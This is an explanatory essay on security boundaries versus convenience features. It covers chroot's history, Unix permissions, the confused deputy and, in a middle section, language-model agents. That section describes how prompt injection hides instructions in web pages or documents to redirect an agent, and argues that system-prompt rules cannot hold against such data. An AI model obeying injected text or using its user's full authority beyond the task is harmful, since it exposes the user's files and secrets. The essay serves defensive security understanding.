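# Convenience features mistaken for security boundaries, from chroot to system prompts

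## What makes something a security boundary

A *security boundary* separates parties with different levels of trust. Its maintainer promises that it will hold against an adversary and promises to fix it when it fails. A *convenience feature* is built to organise work, save effort or prevent accidents, and carries no such promise. A security boundary is like the locked door of a bank vault, while a convenience feature is like the rope that shows customers where to queue, which works only if they are willing to follow it.

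For as long as people have shared computers, they have relied on controls meant for cooperative users as if those controls could stop attackers. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted staff with different security clearances to use the same machines, and it asked a panel of experts what that would take. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the designers of commercial systems had never imagined deliberate attacks, and that any controls in those systems were there "to contain accidents or errors". Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made the distinction explicit. They wrote that careful design can make it as unlikely as one likes that a user will bypass a control by accident, but that the control has little value as protection if a user can bypass it deliberately.

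Programmers have since repeated the confusion with chroot (a Unix call that changes which directory a program treats as the top of the file system), file permissions, web page frames and the consent dialogs in Windows. The same question of whether a feature is a security boundary now arises for the instructions, training and lists of permitted actions used to control AI systems.

### How Microsoft sorts the parts of Windows

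A convenience feature and a security boundary can look identical from the outside, because nothing in a dialog box shows what its maker would do if somebody got past it. Microsoft's Security Servicing Criteria for Windows, first published in September 2018 and last revised in May 2026, set out which reported flaws the company intends to fix with a security update and which may wait for a later version. The criteria divide the parts of Windows into four classes.

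| Class | Meaning | Examples | Does Microsoft intend to repair a bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separates the code and data of parties with different levels of trust | One user from another; ordinary programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system | Yes, if it is severe enough |
| Security feature | Builds on the boundaries to give robust protection against a specific threat | BitLocker, which keeps the encrypted disk of a switched-off device unreadable | Yes, if it is severe enough |
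| Defence-in-depth feature | Adds protection, but may have limits by design | Random placement of programs in memory; User Account Control, the Windows consent dialog | Not by default |
| Non-boundary | Does some other job and offers no robust separation | Windows Server Containers; the line between an administrator and the kernel | Not by default |

Microsoft lists only three non-boundaries, which it describes as components "commonly mistaken as boundaries". It doesn't claim that the list is complete, because its general rule is that nothing in Windows is a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one. A developer can therefore rely on a part of the system as a boundary only if it is among the ten that Microsoft has named.

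A component's purpose does not show whether its vendor intends to fix flaws in it. AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both exist to stop unapproved programs from running, but Microsoft intends to fix flaws in Application Control and by default does not fix those in AppLocker. The commitment for Application Control excludes bypasses that work through a program the policy already permits.

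A security boundary runs between two particular parties rather than belonging to a component. Tampering with the kernel crosses a boundary when an ordinary program does it, but not when an administrator does, because administrators already control the machine's security and can switch its protections off.

All this suggests a practical test, which is whether the maintainer treats a bypass of the mechanism as a vulnerability to repair. Similarly, Microsoft's 2007 essay *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* defines a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass through unless a security policy authorises it. Under this definition, a bypass is a security bug only if it crosses such a boundary, no matter how easy it is or how much it exposes.

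The test is whether the maintainer has promised to fix flaws in a mechanism, not how strong the mechanism is. The same essay recommends that administrators on Windows XP run risky programs under a weakened version of their own account, although malicious code written for that arrangement could escape it. So few people used it that attackers had not bothered to try. A mechanism can hold for years simply because attackers aren't interested in it. A maintainer may also work on flaws it never promised to fix. Microsoft, for example, keeps improving many of its defence-in-depth features and pays bounties for flaws in some of them. Even where it does promise a fix, the flaw has to be severe enough and the repair commercially reasonable.

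Some features fall between boundaries and conveniences. Microsoft's severity ratings for Windows recognise "security assurances", functions that customers expect to protect them because the company has said or implied that they will. A shortcoming in one of these may lead to a public advisory. A vendor's statements can therefore create something like an obligation, even for features that are not on its list of security boundaries.

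### The reference monitor and three design principles

A promise needs a mechanism that can keep it. The Air Force panel worried most about the malicious user, a person with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. Its proposed defence was the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

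1. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves and have to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied the three requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system ran. That breaks the second requirement, that the monitor check every access. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor breaks the third, because 200,000 to 300,000 instructions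 are too many to verify. It also breaks the first, because several successful penetration exercises had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

Nobody knows how to build systems without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered designers eight principles. Three of them bear directly on the difference between convenience features and security boundaries.

- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object for authority. A door that consulted the staff register this morning consults it again this afternoon, in case the firm dismissed the badge-holder at noon.
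- **Least privilege:** every program and every user works with the smallest set of powers the job needs. An airline lets a reservations agent make and cancel bookings but withholds the power to print the whole passenger list.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** access depends on a permission, and where there is no rule the answer is no. A doorman with a guest list turns away anyone whose name is missing.

The reason for the last principle is how mistakes come to light. If the host leaves a guest off the guest list, the guest complains at once and the host corrects it. If the doorman instead has a list of troublemakers and the host leaves one off, the troublemaker walks in and nobody hears about it. In computing, the guest list is an *allowlist*, which permits what is on it and blocks the rest or sends it for approval. The list of troublemakers is a *denylist*, which blocks what is on it and permits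 the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Almost four decades later, Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become a staple of the profession but complete mediation had failed to thrive.

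### How a language model receives its instructions

A large language model is a program that continues text one *token* at a time, where a token is a number that stands for a word or piece of a word. Developers steer the model partly with a *system prompt*, text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave, and with *refusal training*, which makes it decline certain requests. A common training method rewards the answers that human judges prefer. The judges disagree and make errors, so according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, such training cannot give security teams strong assurance.

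An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software, called the *harness*, passes it text and carries out its *tool calls*, the requests it writes to run a command or open a page. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together, which is sensible because neither can do the job alone.

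*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness assembles a list of messages and gives each one a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of how much weight the model should give it. A server turns the list into a single prompt, which becomes a single sequence of tokens. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

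The developer's rules, the user's request and whatever a tool has fetched all reach the model through one channel. The roles are labels inside the text, which the model has learned to follow more or less reliably.

Bolin's account shows the difference between a rule in that text and a rule outside it. One message that Codex inserts describes its *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can reach. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other providers must enforce their own limits, since the wording of the message can't extend the sandbox to them.

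*Prompt injection* exploits the single channel by hiding instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or a document, to redirect what the model does. *GreyZone* (2026) emphasizes that the content has no authority to give the instructions it contains. A conventional program could enforce that restriction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers insert commands into a database through a form field. Programmers can fix SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and they can make it keep the two apart. A current language model only predicts the next token and enforces no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix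 this completely.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. The user is usually the adversary in a jailbreak, but more often the victim in prompt injection.

A rule in a system prompt falls well short of Anderson's requirements. It reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the data can therefore override the rule, however careful the wording or the training. A model with billions of adjustable numbers is also far too complex to analyse completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as a possible attacker, much as an operating system treats any program that calls on it. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but security must not depend on its behaviour alone.

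AI developers have adopted the language of defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. This is a reasonable strategy, but Microsoft uses the same phrase for Windows features that it does not promise to fix. Combining such layers does not create a security boundary unless someone promises that the combination will hold.

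The practical test still works on AI products, though less neatly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws often involve probabilistic behavior, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection in an AI system by its consequences. The flaw is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft does not count getting a service to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability. It therefore treats the long-standing separation between users as a security boundary, but not the secrecy of the system prompt.

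To tell a convenience feature from a security boundary, one has to examine a mechanism's history and documentation as well as its behaviour. The main questions are what its makers built it for, who came to rely on it for security, what it stops and what gets past it, and what its maintainers promise.

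## chroot, a changed root directory that became a jail

Unix keeps all its files in one tree. The top of the tree is the root directory, written as a single slash. To find /etc/passwd, the system starts at the root, opens the directory "etc" and looks up the file "passwd" in it. The chroot call (short for "change root") makes a different directory the root for a running program.

### What the call changes

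After a running program, or *process*, calls chroot with the name of a directory, the system looks up every path that begins with a slash from that directory instead of from the real top of the tree. The change also applies to any process that the program starts afterwards. According to the current Linux man-pages entry, *chroot(2)*, the call changes one ingredient in path lookup "and does nothing else". Normally only the superuser can make the call. This is the administrator's account, which can override almost any restriction on the machine. Unix users also call it "root", although it has nothing to do with the root directory.

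Suppose an administrator confines a public download server to the directory /srv/files. A visitor who asks for /manuals/printer.txt gets the file whose full path is /srv/files/manuals/printer.txt. If the visitor asks for /etc/passwd, which on Unix is the list of accounts, the server looks for /srv/files/etc/passwd and finds either nothing or a harmless stand-in that the administrator left there. No path the visitor can type leads to the real list.

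This setup takes some work because the server can't reach the machine's ordinary programs either, so the administrator has to copy whatever the server needs into /srv/files. On some systems that includes shared libraries, the common code that programs load when they start, as Geiger (1989) reminded other Unix users in *Using chroot() (was:) Secure (regular) Scripts*.

Now suppose an attacker finds a bug that lets them run their own code inside the server. Chroot still limits which files that code can name, but it leaves nearly everything else alone:

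- Other processes remain within reach. Confined and unconfined programs compete for the same processor time and share one set of process numbers. Watt (1983), in *Security*, pointed out that a confined superuser could therefore kill programs belonging to people outside.
- The network does not change. According to the handbook for FreeBSD, a free descendant of the Unix developed at Berkeley, confined processes share the machine's networking and its set of users with everything else.
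- There is still only one kernel, and a flaw in it is as useful to a confined attacker as to any other.
- The superuser keeps its powers. Edge (2007), in *What chroot() is really for*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, warned that anyone who can call chroot can trivially get around it.
- Files and directories that the process had already opened stay open, even if they lie outside the new root.

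### Where the call came from

For about twenty years the usual account of chroot's origin was wrong. It came from a footnote in a 2000 paper about FreeBSD, and its source was Kirk McKusick, who had worked on Berkeley's Unix. He said that, according to the code history, his colleague Bill Joy had added chroot on 18 March 1982. McKusick's "best guess" was that Joy wanted to build the next release of the system using only the files in that release's own directory. This is a sensible use for chroot, because it ensures that the software doesn't depend on a stray file elsewhere on the machine.

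*Chroot Origins*, a 2020 blog post, compared the surviving source code and found that Joy had only moved the call from one file to another. Chroot was not in Sixth Edition Unix but was already in the Seventh, which Bell Labs released in 1979. The original is a single line of code that checks that the caller is the superuser and then changes the process's record of its root directory. The same line appears in every Berkeley release up to the one that Joy had supposedly added it to. Losh (2020), in *svn commit*, corrected FreeBSD's manual that June and recorded that McKusick agreed. Losh's note describes the 1982 change slightly differently, as a switch to automatically generated code, but in both accounts the call existed before that change.

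Berkeley's early manuals left out chroot, so anyone who relied on them could easily have mistaken it for a later addition. The relevant page of the Unix Programmer's Manual for 3BSD, an early Berkeley release, covers only the ordinary call for changing directory. In 1983 Harris, in *Security*, asked other Unix users why the 4.1BSD manuals still did not mention chroot.

The date is therefore settled, but we still don't know why chroot was added. The Seventh Edition UNIX Programmer's Manual describes it in two sentences and gives no reason for it. McKusick guessed why Joy might have added the call, but Joy did not add it. McKusick also remembered that chroot's only early use was building the system. This is better evidence, but it applies to Berkeley, not Bell Labs. As late as 2017, Toomey passed on a computer historian's question about who had invented the call, in *V7 chroot author?*.

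Some evidence also suggests that people at AT&T, the owner of Bell Labs, took an early interest in confinement. Harris had found an undocumented feature in the login program of System III, a later AT&T version of Unix, that could log a user into a "subsystem" with its own root directory and password file. System V, the next version, kept and extended the feature, so Harris concluded that it wasn't just a hack. Somebody at AT&T was evidently using chroot to keep groups of users apart by the early 1980s. Whether they expected it to stop an attacker is unknown. Building and testing software remains the most likely original purpose, but this is an inference from how people remember using the call.

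### From guest accounts to the first "jail"

In *Security*, a post to a Usenet discussion group for Unix experts on 6 July 1983, McLinden proposed chroot as a defence against hostile users. McLinden recommended educating colleagues who were mischievous but friendly. For strangers who would do real harm if they could, McLinden suggested a guest login whose root was a guest directory. Administrators could go further and set up separate systems on one machine, each with its own superuser and "completely secure" from the others.

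The same evening, Woods (1983), in *chroot()*, reported trying the idea on a Seventh Edition machine at MIT and escaping immediately, because that version of the kernel did not stop a program from moving up the directory tree past its new root. McLinden had tested the idea and insisted that it worked. Both were right, since they were using different versions of Unix. System III and 4.1BSD had already fixed the problem, and Harris posted a fix of a few lines for people who still ran the Seventh Edition. Harris told readers that with this fix they could "feel free to use chroot()".

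That advice was too optimistic for McLinden's more ambitious plan. John Haller replied in the same thread that the repair was far from sufficient if the confined user was a superuser, who had many other ways to gain control of the machine. McLinden backed down a little, explaining that the proposal was meant for casual users, such as students running Lisp. Watt pointed out that a separate set of files is not a separate machine, but thought the idea still had "a lot of merit" because it put the main system's data out of reach. Where the hardware allowed it, Watt preferred to give the guests a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

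Within a week, the Usenet group had raised most of the objections that Linux developers would raise again in 2007. But in 1989 members of the same group were still recommending chroot for guest logins without passwords, and Geiger called it "a very good precaution". Macgirvin, in *Using chroot() (was:) Secure (regular) Scripts*, had tried to build such a login and met "a myriad of pitfalls". Securing it took more work than writing a small set of safe programs from scratch would have.

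Network services were a more natural fit. A server that hands files to strangers needs to read only a few directories, and it can call chroot before it touches any path a stranger has supplied, as many servers did. In 2007 a reader of Slashdot's *When Not to Use chroot* recalled that developers of such programs had often recommended chroot in their documentation as a security measure, even for programs that ran as the superuser. Administrators would have had little reason to doubt this advice.

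The word "jail" appears in Bill Cheswick's *An Evening with Berferd*, an account of an intruder who attacked AT&T Bell Laboratories in January 1991. Cheswick, who ran the laboratory's internet gateway, wanted to watch the intruder without putting anything valuable at risk. At first he pretended to be the computer, typing plausible replies by hand. When this became tiring, he asked colleagues whether a chroot environment would be safe. They said it wasn't perfectly secure, but escape would be very difficult if certain programs were missing. Cheswick's team then built what they called a chroot "Jail", filled it with tempting files and removed the programs that would have given it away.

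The intruder spent a lot of time in the Jail, and nothing in Cheswick's account suggests that he got out. But chroot does not restrict network access, and when he returned in May he used the Jail to probe computers elsewhere, though he broke into none of them. Cheswick let this continue so he could log the attacks and warn the targets, until managers had the Jail shut down on 3 May. Cheswick concluded that the Jail had not been worth the effort, because such a jail is too hard to get right and is "never quite secure". He thought a spare machine, with a second machine monitoring its traffic, would have been better. The name "jail" caught on anyway, although it implies more security than Cheswick claimed.

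### The Linux dispute of 2007

The developers of Linux refused to make any such promise. In 1996 Elliot Lee proposed changing chroot to protect programs that used it carelessly. Torvalds (1996), the creator of Linux, rejected the proposal. He argued that a program that needs to be secure should not depend on behaviour that is not "portable or guaranteed", and that people who relied on chroot would still have to know what they were doing after the change.

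The argument returned in September 2007, when a developer sent the kernel mailing list a patch meant to stop the superuser from using chroot to escape a changed root. The Linux manual already described this escape, but the patch's supporters considered it a bug. David Newall (2007) thought it "self-evident" that chroot's prime purpose was to aid security. He accepted that a superuser could escape by other means, but argued that chroot itself should not provide a way out.

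Alan Cox (2007), a senior Linux developer, answered that, as far as Cox knew, the chroot call had come largely from debugging and testing. Cox argued that closing one way out would achieve nothing, like shutting one of 10,000 open gates in a fence. The next day Cox wrote that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool", adding that people had built security tools from it, such as the BSD jails, but that those were quite different.

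The patch would also have removed behaviour that people were using. Davidsen (2007) quoted two other participants who opposed it. One had used the existing behaviour to build software for other kinds of computer. The other, Theodore Ts'o, objected that the change would break published standards in order to make chroot something it is not. The argument from standards was the weaker of the two, since newer versions of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems omit chroot. Another participant called the supposed hole "a convenience feature" because it let an installer place programs under one root while reading its archives from another. This participant added that chroot might become a security feature only if something else prevented the superuser from reaching the hardware.

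Both sides got the history wrong. One participant claimed that chroot's designers had meant it to confine even the superuser. Adrian Bunk, quoted in a message of 27 September, asked for a source and pointed to a manual that dated the call to Berkeley's 4.2BSD in 1983, four years after it first appeared. The correct date would not have settled much either, because a feature's original purpose doesn't determine what it can safely do now.

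Cox and most of chroot's defenders had different attackers in mind. Cox was talking about the superuser, whom chroot cannot hold, while most defenders were talking about a server running under an ordinary account. Administrators sometimes confined the name server BIND and the web server Apache in this way, and Edge accepted that this would work even after an attacker had taken over the server, provided that the attacker had no way to gain greater privileges. A single flawed program inside the directory could provide one if it ran with the superuser's rights, so Edge thought it "probably safest" not to use chroot as a security tool at all.

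Some people with practical experience thought this went too far. A software developer posting as wahern (2007) replied that BIND, OpenSSH, qmail and several other servers all used chroot, and that it had "mitigated the impact" of serious and widespread attacks on them. The comment cites published advisories but no particular break-in, so it is only moderate evidence. Another reader, in *Comments on "What chroot() is really for"*, described a script on Adobe's website that had recently returned any file a visitor asked for, including the password file. Adobe had not confined the script. The reader argued that if it had, the bug would still have been bad, but visitors could not have used it to reach unrelated parts of the machine.

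Chroot can add some protection even when an administrator has set the file permissions properly, though one sceptic replied that it added nothing in that case. Unix deliberately lets every user read many files, including the list of accounts, which a local user may need but a server that talks to hostile strangers usually does not. Some years earlier, Wagner (2001), a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the related point that chroot was "potentially valuable" because, on all but the most painstakingly configured systems, an attacker who controls any account might as well control the machine.

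The defenders were probably right that chroot had done some good. But the Linux developers had not promised to fix it, so an administrator who relied on it was relying on their own careful configuration. The current Linux man-pages entry rules out using chroot for "any kind of security purpose".

### FreeBSD jails and containers

Long before this dispute, FreeBSD's developers had built what many people wanted chroot to be. *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000) describes a design for companies that rent out space on shared machines, where each customer wants to be the superuser of a private system and has no reason to trust the others. McLinden had proposed much the same arrangement in 1983.

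A jail changes the root directory, as chroot does, and also restricts most of what chroot leaves unrestricted. Kamp and Watson describe these additions in *The Jail Partitioning Solution*, a section of the same paper. A process inside a jail can't see, signal or debug any process outside it, and can use only one network address, which the administrator assigns. The superuser inside a jail can still read any file there, whoever owns it, but can't create the special files that give access to hardware. FreeBSD also blocked the known ways of breaking out of chroot. A process that enters a jail can't leave it, and neither can any process it starts.

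According to the paper, jails do not prevent covert channels (hidden ways for two programs to pass information), and two jailed programs may talk openly over the network. Jails also did not divide up the processor's time, so one customer could slow down another. The current manual entry, FreeBSD's *chroot(2)* (2025), therefore slightly overstates their protection when it recommends jails "for complete isolation". Still, FreeBSD's documentation states plainly that a jailed process may not get out, and chroot on Linux never came with that commitment.

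Linux developers later built similar protections from kernel features called *namespaces*, which each give a process its own view of one thing, such as the files or the network. A *container* combines several of these views so that a program appears to have a machine to itself. In 2015, a commenter on Edge's article called chroot "the first version of containers". Another commenter, in 2007, had recommended replacing chroot with namespaces, saying a process could not escape them, but added that security was not the "primary point" of namespaces either.

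Containers restrict much more than a hand-built chroot directory does, but ordinary containers still share the host's kernel. If an attacker inside one finds a flaw in that kernel, the separate views of files and networks may no longer contain the attacker, so it is risky to treat a container as a security boundary. Microsoft, for example, does not consider Windows Server Containers a security boundary.

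### The sudo flaw of 2025

Chroot can also create a weakness where there was none. In July 1983 Jack Jansen asked in the Usenet discussion why only the superuser could use the call, and what harm users could do by restricting themselves to part of the file tree. Mashey (1983) had explained the danger a few days earlier in *chroot()*. Some programs run with the superuser's powers and rely on certain files, such as the list of accounts, to determine who may do what. A user who could change the root directory could give such a program forged copies of those files.

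Forty-two years later this happened to sudo, a program that lets approved users of Linux and macOS run commands as the superuser. It had an option to run a command under a different root directory. On 30 June 2025, Mirch reported in *Vulnerability advisory* that the option allowed any local user to gain full control of the machine, even one with no permission to run anything through sudo. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32463, and its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

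Sudo runs with superuser privileges while it checks whether a command is allowed. A 2023 change made it look up files under the user's chosen root before the check had finished, so it could load a system configuration file that an attacker had written. This let an attacker cross the boundary between ordinary users and the superuser, which sudo exists to enforce, without breaking out of a changed root. FreeBSD has a safer way to let ordinary users call chroot. The administrator must first enable it, and the process must give up the ability to gain new privileges, so that it can't then trick a privileged program.

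The flaw affected sudo versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17. The University of Toronto warned in *Notification regarding two new vulnerabilities in SUDO* that the default configuration was vulnerable, so machines were at risk even if nobody on them had ever used the option. The developers released a fixed version, 1.9.17p1, in June 2025, and working attack code was public by July. At the end of September, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Warned of Exploited Sudo Vulnerability*. Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued an alert on 2 October (CSA Singapore, 2025).

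The repaired version reverses the 2023 change and marks the chroot option as deprecated, meaning it still exists but people should stop using it. The University of Toronto advised its staff to avoid the option even after updating, because setting it up incorrectly could make a system less secure.

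## Unix file permissions, which separate users but not programs

The sudo flaw was serious because it let one user take over another's powers. Unix file permissions are also meant to keep users apart, and unlike chroot, they are a real security boundary. The kernel enforces them against hostile users as well as careless ones, and developers treat a way around them as a vulnerability. But it is a mistake to expect them to protect people from the programs they run themselves.

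### What the kernel compares

Every user of a Unix machine has a number, called a user ID, and belongs to at least one numbered group. Every file has its owner's user ID, the number of one group and nine yes-or-no settings, called permission bits. These bits determine whether the owner, the members of the group and everyone else may read the file, write to it or run it as a program. People usually write them as three digits, for the owner, the group and everyone else in that order. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running.

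Suppose Alice owns a file of salaries that belongs to the group "payroll" and has the mode 640. The 6 is 4 for read plus 2 for write, so Alice can read and change the file. The 4 lets members of payroll read it, and the 0 gives everyone else no access. Bob, who is in payroll, can therefore read the file, but Carol, who is not, can't.

| Who starts the program | What matches | Digit that applies | What the program may do |
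|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Owner | 6 | Read and write |
| Bob | Group | 4 | Read |
| Carol | Neither | 0 | Nothing |

Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Ken Thompson at Bell Labs, gave the order of the check in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977). The kernel compares the user ID of the running program with that of the file's owner. If they match, it applies the owner's digit. If they differ but the groups match, it applies the group's digit, and otherwise the last one. It stops at the first match, so with the mode 040 Alice's colleagues in payroll could read the file, but she couldn't until she changed the mode.

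These permissions don't depend on a program's purpose. Alice's spreadsheet program and a game she downloaded both run under her user ID, so both can read and rewrite the salaries file. The game could even change the file's mode to 644, which would let Carol read it too.

File permissions also have smaller gaps. The kernel checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that already has it open keeps its access if Alice later tightens the mode. This falls short of the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Directories use the same nine bits with different meanings, and write permission on a directory lets a user create and delete files in it. Carol can't read the salaries, but she could delete the file if Alice had left the directory open to everyone. Ritchie called the mere existence of a superuser, whom these checks don't stop, a "blemish on any protection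 scheme".

### A system for colleagues

The first Unix machines served people who mostly worked for the same employer. Ritchie and Thompson (1974), in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, counted about 100 installations, most of them used for jobs such as preparing patent applications, collecting fault data from telephone switches and recording service orders. Unix then had permissions for a file's owner and for all other users, but not yet for groups.

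By 1977 Unix had all nine permission bits, but Ritchie wrote that the system "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". For example, it didn't limit each user's disk space, so a program could fill the whole disk through malice or a bug. The remedy was to work out afterwards who had done it and "take appropriate action". That is a reasonable policy in an office, and Ritchie reported that such trouble was rare at Bell Labs, where he and his colleagues had not met any malicious users.

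He thought more highly of the permissions, which he considered "(almost) adequate theoretically" for protecting information, and attributed most of the remaining problems to how people used them. Unix programs had traditionally created files that anyone could read and write. The version he described let users choose which permissions to withhold from new files, but the default still let everybody on the machine read them. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, new files would have been private unless their owners chose to share them.

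Lettieri (2023), in *Notes on “On the Security of UNIX” by D. M. Ritchie*, judged that most of what the paper described remains true in some form. (Lettieri also places its first publication in 1975, two years before the date on the surviving text.)

The permission bits began as a way for colleagues to share a machine. The kernel enforced them whether or not users cooperated, which set them apart from a convenience feature. When universities and companies later put strangers on the same machines, the bits could still protect users from one another, provided somebody had set the modes properly and kept the superuser's programs free of flaws.

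### Ambient authority

Ritchie mentioned the other problem only in passing. Unix came with a program for encrypting files, and he warned that its users were trusting the administrator not to install a version that secretly saved every password. File permissions don't protect against such a program, because the victim runs it and types in the password.

The general name for this weakness is *ambient authority*, the power a program has merely because of who started it, regardless of the program's purpose. Miller, Yee and Shapiro define it in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. In their example, Unix permissions, a program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request either succeeds or fails.

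There was a good reason to separate users rather than programs. A file's permissions have to specify who or what may use it, and an administrator can keep track of a few dozen people, but programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep a list of them up to date. As a result, users can't follow the principle of least privilege by starting a program with only the part of their authority that it needs. Miller and colleagues rate least privilege as "infeasible" under Unix permissions. They were arguing for a rival design, but this point is hard to dispute. An administrator can work around the limit by creating extra accounts for particular programs, as many do for servers, but this still doesn't distinguish one run of a program from another.

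### The confused deputy

Ambient authority also causes trouble when the program isn't malicious. The classic case happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The company wanted statistics on how customers used its compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records.

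A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. One customer had learned the billing file's name and supplied it. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the customer did not. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

The faulty part is surprisingly hard to find. Hardy considered having the compiler reject any file in that directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put their output there. The compiler could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler every time the company added one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

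Hardy saw the compiler as a deputy with one authority from the customer and another from Tymshare, but no way to tell the operating system which one to use. Tymshare then let programs choose between the two, but some soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Unix creates deputies of the same kind through its set-user-ID bit, which makes a program run with the authority of its owner instead of the person who starts it. For example, a game can record players' high scores in a table that they can't edit themselves. The program's author then has to make sure that nobody can use the owner's authority for anything else. An early Unix mail program ran as the superuser, and Ritchie reported that anyone could use it to mail themselves somebody else's private file.

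Hardy wanted to replace names with *capabilities*, unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who had none for the billing file could not direct output there. Hardy worked for a company that made an operating system of this kind, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on his product. A Unix program that opens a file receives a number called a file descriptor, which it can pass to another program, and Miller and colleagues consider these descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. They concede that capabilities don't make confusion impossible, since a program that holds several and tries each until one works can still use the wrong one.

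Hardy also noted in passing that anyone who runs a program gives it their authority. This makes possible a *Trojan horse*, a program that appears useful but is hostile. Unlike the billing file problem, which required an honest program with authority from two sources, a Trojan horse requires only that one user start it.

### One user, many strangers' programs

The lack of separation between programs mattered less when Unix was new. A Unix machine in 1974 had many users but few programs from outside, so users had more to fear from each other than from the software they ran. That year, Ritchie and Thompson described a long list of software, from compilers to a form-letter generator, and wrote that all these programs "were written locally".

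On a personal computer, one person owns nearly all the files that matter, and most of the software comes from people the owner has never met. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the typical user of its coding agent already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Those packages run under the user's ID, which matches the ID of the files' owner, so the kernel gives them the same access as the user.

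The permissions still protect the operating system, since an ordinary program can't overwrite the superuser's files. But the owner can reinstall an operating system in an afternoon, and can't reinstall lost photographs or undo the theft of a password. Software nonetheless continues to rely on permissions to guard secrets. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, won't use a private key from a file that other users can read. That protects Alice's key from Carol, but a hostile package that Alice installs runs with her permissions, so it can read the key too.

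Android uses Unix permissions to separate programs by giving each app its own user ID and running it as a separate process. Two apps on one person's phone are therefore separated in the same way as two people's accounts on a shared computer. If a game tries to read an email app's data, the kernel denies access because the IDs differ. Android's *Application Sandbox* states that the design rests on "decades-old UNIX-style user separation of processes and file permissions".

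User IDs alone did not fully separate Android apps, because Unix lets a file's owner decide who else may read it, and on Android the owner is the app. Careless developers opened their apps' data to every other app on the phone, which led to leaks and confused deputies. The default mode for an app's private directory, 751, was also loose. Its final 1 let other apps reach a file inside if they knew its name, though they couldn't list the directory's contents. For newer apps, Android changed the default to 700, which gives access only to the owner.

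An app could still override that default. From Android 9, each newer app therefore runs under its own set of rules in SELinux, a Linux mechanism whose restrictions the app itself can't relax. These rules stop the app from making its data readable to all. Android 8 added another layer, which limits the requests an app may make to the kernel. An attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of a properly configured sandbox, though the Android project doesn't claim that any single layer is invulnerable.

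Separate identities suit phone apps because most of them use only their own data. Desktop programs are harder to separate. A programmer expects the editor, the compiler and the backup tool to work on the same files, so giving each its own identity would interfere with nearly all of their work.

### AI agents that act as their user

Coding agents are among the programs users most want to give broad access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine with access to the user's files, shell and network, and Anthropic writes that coding agents have limited usefulness without this access. Unix applies the same permission checks to the agent's commands as to the user's own. If Alice starts an agent to tidy up some old code, it can also read any salary file that Alice can read, unless something other than file permissions prevents it.

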